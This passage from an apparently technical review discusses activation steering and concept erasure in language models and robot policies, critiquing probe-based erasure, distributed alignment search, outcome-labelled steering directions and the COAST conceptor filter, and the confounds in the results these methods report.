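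If the erasure was incomplete, running the model isn't enough to show whether it depends on the erased information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which an activation stores the same label y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads only the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the model also gets y from the second number, its accuracy won't change, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it never depended on y.

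In this example, the mean difference instead points along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0). More generally, removing the mean difference gives both groups the same average, which leaves no difference that an ordinary linear probe can use. This may explain why Cho and colleagues still found an AUROC of 0.75 after removing 32 successive probe directions from Qwen2-7B's activations, although RLACE had lowered it to 0.51. Those 32 directions may have missed much of the difference between the two averages.

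Jiang tested erasure on small sequence models that track a state as they process input, such as how many brackets are open. In one pretrained model, removing a single probe direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing directions until no linear probe beat chance eliminated almost all of its accuracy. Across the two pretrained models, this full erasure reduced accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. The method only ensures that linear probes fail, so information stored in a non-linear form could survive.

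Erasing an outcome-labelled direction by removing the mean difference also removes whatever confounds that difference contains. If accuracy then falls, it depended on something along the direction, but that could be the model's estimate of difficulty or its tendency to write out the working.

### Swapping part of an activation

*Distributed alignment search* asks how many dimensions a property occupies. It looks for k perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix R, such that swapping two examples' components along them also swaps the outcome. If h_A comes from a correct example and h_B from an incorrect one, the altered activation is

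h_A′ = h_A + RRᵀ(h_B − h_A)

Everything outside the k dimensions stays as it was in A. In the full test, the model continues from h_A′, and the researcher checks whether its output matches what it would produce from B's state.

Cho and colleagues ran the search on stored activations and trained R to flip a classifier's prediction. Their result that the causal effect fits in at most five dimensions therefore applies to the classifier, not the model's answers. Even for the classifier, five dimensions is not a sharp limit. For Qwen2-7B, the AUROC was 0.909 with one dimension, 0.916 with three and 0.894 with 32.

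### Labels from interventions

All these directions start from a correlation with success, and researchers test whether they affect the output only afterwards. Mehrafarin and Konstas started with the effect on the output instead. In their probing experiment, they copied activations from step-by-step reasoning into a prompt that asks for an immediate answer, and labelled each activation by whether this led to the right answer. They then built directions from those labels. About 17% of copies led to the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

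For each question, they averaged the activations that worked (c₊) and those that failed (c₋), and computed a direction from c₊ − 0.5c₋. Before the model wrote anything, they rotated the model's last prompt activation onto that direction, keeping its length the same. Both averages come from the same chain of reasoning, so question difficulty cancels out.

| Averaged over 25 tasks | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens | Qwen accuracy | Qwen tokens |
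|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Question's own direction | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| Average of failed activations | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |
| Direction averaged over the task | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

The direction even corrected 64% of the questions that Llama had got wrong under both prompts, and 70% for Qwen.

These labels require the answer key, so the comparison with step-by-step reasoning is less impressive than it looks. For Llama, each question had about 185 activations that could be copied, and at least one of them produced the correct answer on 96% of questions. Using the answer key to choose a successful copy would therefore score 96%, and the averaged direction keeps much of that advantage.

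The direction may also represent the answer itself. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes", any activation that makes the model write "yes" counts as a success. Mehrafarin and Konstas intervened in late layers, where activations more directly affect which word the model writes next. In their tests, the models answered true-or-false logic problems within two or three tokens. Changing the answer labels after building the direction would test this explanation.

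The GSM8K result is harder to explain that way. Llama matched the accuracy of step-by-step prompting with brief calculations averaging 39 tokens, about a fifth of the length. As in COMPASS, steering seems to start the model working on the problem.

Little of the benefit is shared between questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas applied each task's average direction to the same questions it came from, which should favour it, and found no gain in accuracy. They also used a regression model to predict each question's direction from the immediate-answer prompt, and this didn't improve accuracy either. Yet probes for the same labels transferred above chance in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks, for both models, so successful activations do have something in common that a probe can detect.

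### Models that already reason at length

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, steered models that write long reasoning before every answer, so getting the models to start writing out their reasoning can't explain a gain in accuracy. The researchers had noticed that in correct responses, the answer tokens tend to attend to the reasoning in order and return to its key steps. They scored responses on this pattern, then kept the top 80% of correct responses and the bottom 80% of incorrect ones. They computed one steering vector for the reasoning and one for the answer, each the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

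On GSM8K, ordinary mean-difference steering raised the accuracy of a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama 8B from 85.8% to 86.7%, and selecting the responses first raised it to 88.1%. The best variant reached 88.4%, a gain of 2.6 points. The other models gained 1.1 to 2.1 points on GSM8K. On 60 harder competition problems, the largest gain was four more correct answers.

These gains are consistent across three models and several benchmarks, though many are small enough for random variation between runs to matter. Because responses were selected by attention, the vector combines correctness with an orderly way of using the reasoning, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign of certainty. Steering did raise the Llama-based model's average confidence, from 82.8% to 84.1%. Wrong responses from models of this kind tend to be longer, so the vector may also favour shorter reasoning.

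### Robots and failure activations

Outcome labels are natural in robotics, where an attempt either completes the task or doesn't. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steered models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Instead of adding a vector, COAST filters the activations through a matrix called a *conceptor*. If R is the covariance matrix of a group of activations, its conceptor is

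C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where a controls how much the filter lets through. A direction with variance λ keeps a share λ / (λ + a⁻²) of its strength. With a = 1, a variance of 9 gives a share of 0.9, and a variance of 0.1 gives a share of 0.09.

COAST computes one conceptor from successful attempts and one from failures, then combines them as "success and not failure". For a single direction with shares p among successes and q among failures, the combined share is

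1 / (1/p + 1/(1 − q) − 1)

The direction keeps 82% of its strength if p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, but only 10% if both are 0.9. So the filter preserves directions that vary among successes but not among failures, and suppresses most others. The calculation first subtracts each group's average, so the difference between the averages does not affect the result. A confound can affect the filter only if it varies more in one group than in the other.

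Miao and colleagues used 15 attempts at each task to build the filter and 30 new ones to test it. On ten kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the success rate of a model called π0.5 rose from 43% to 80% with the best version of the filter, and to 47% with mean-difference steering. They had stopped the model's training early for these tasks because the finished model rarely fails on them. On the more varied RoboCasa tasks, the success rate rose from 40% to 55% with the filter, and to 42% with mean-difference steering.

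Avoiding failure activations explains only part of the improvement. A filter built from successes alone raised π0.5's success rate by 20 points on LIBERO and by 16 on RoboCasa, where the contrastive version raised it by 15. Some of the benefit may come from removing weak, noisy directions. The baselines (mean-difference steering, sparse-autoencoder steering and fine-tuning) don't test this, but a filter of equal strength along random directions would.

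A filter built for one task sometimes helped with another. The gain tended to be larger when the two tasks' failures occupied similar directions, with a correlation of 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa. The gain was not significantly correlated with how similar their successes were. Miao and colleagues conclude that shared failure structure drives transfer, but failure similarity accounts for only 9% and 24% of the variation in the gain. The table of transfers appears to swap source and target tasks, because it lists an 80-point gain for a task that already succeeded 60% of the time.

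### Why ChainSearch may have shown no gain

In the ChainSearch puzzle, neither mean differences nor directly optimised vectors improved accuracy consistently. One likely reason is that the model already writes out its whole search, so steering it to start working through the problem would add nothing. This is an inference, because nobody has tested the same steering method on the same model with and without written working. The ChainSearch experiments also differ from the COMPASS experiments in other ways, such as using a model about a thousand times smaller.

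In discussing earlier work, Nwadike and colleagues similarly argue that steering a behaviour such as reflection can raise accuracy indirectly. This doesn't show that the model has a direction for correctness that can guide it to the right solution. The small improvements that Chen and colleagues report fit this account, since their models had little to gain from being told to reason.

The robot results show that steering can help through something other than written working. Unlike a fixed vector, COAST's filter has an effect that depends on the activation it receives. The same is true of Liu's small network, which raised accuracy on medical questions where fixed vectors had failed. Mehrafarin and Konstas likewise needed a different direction for each question.
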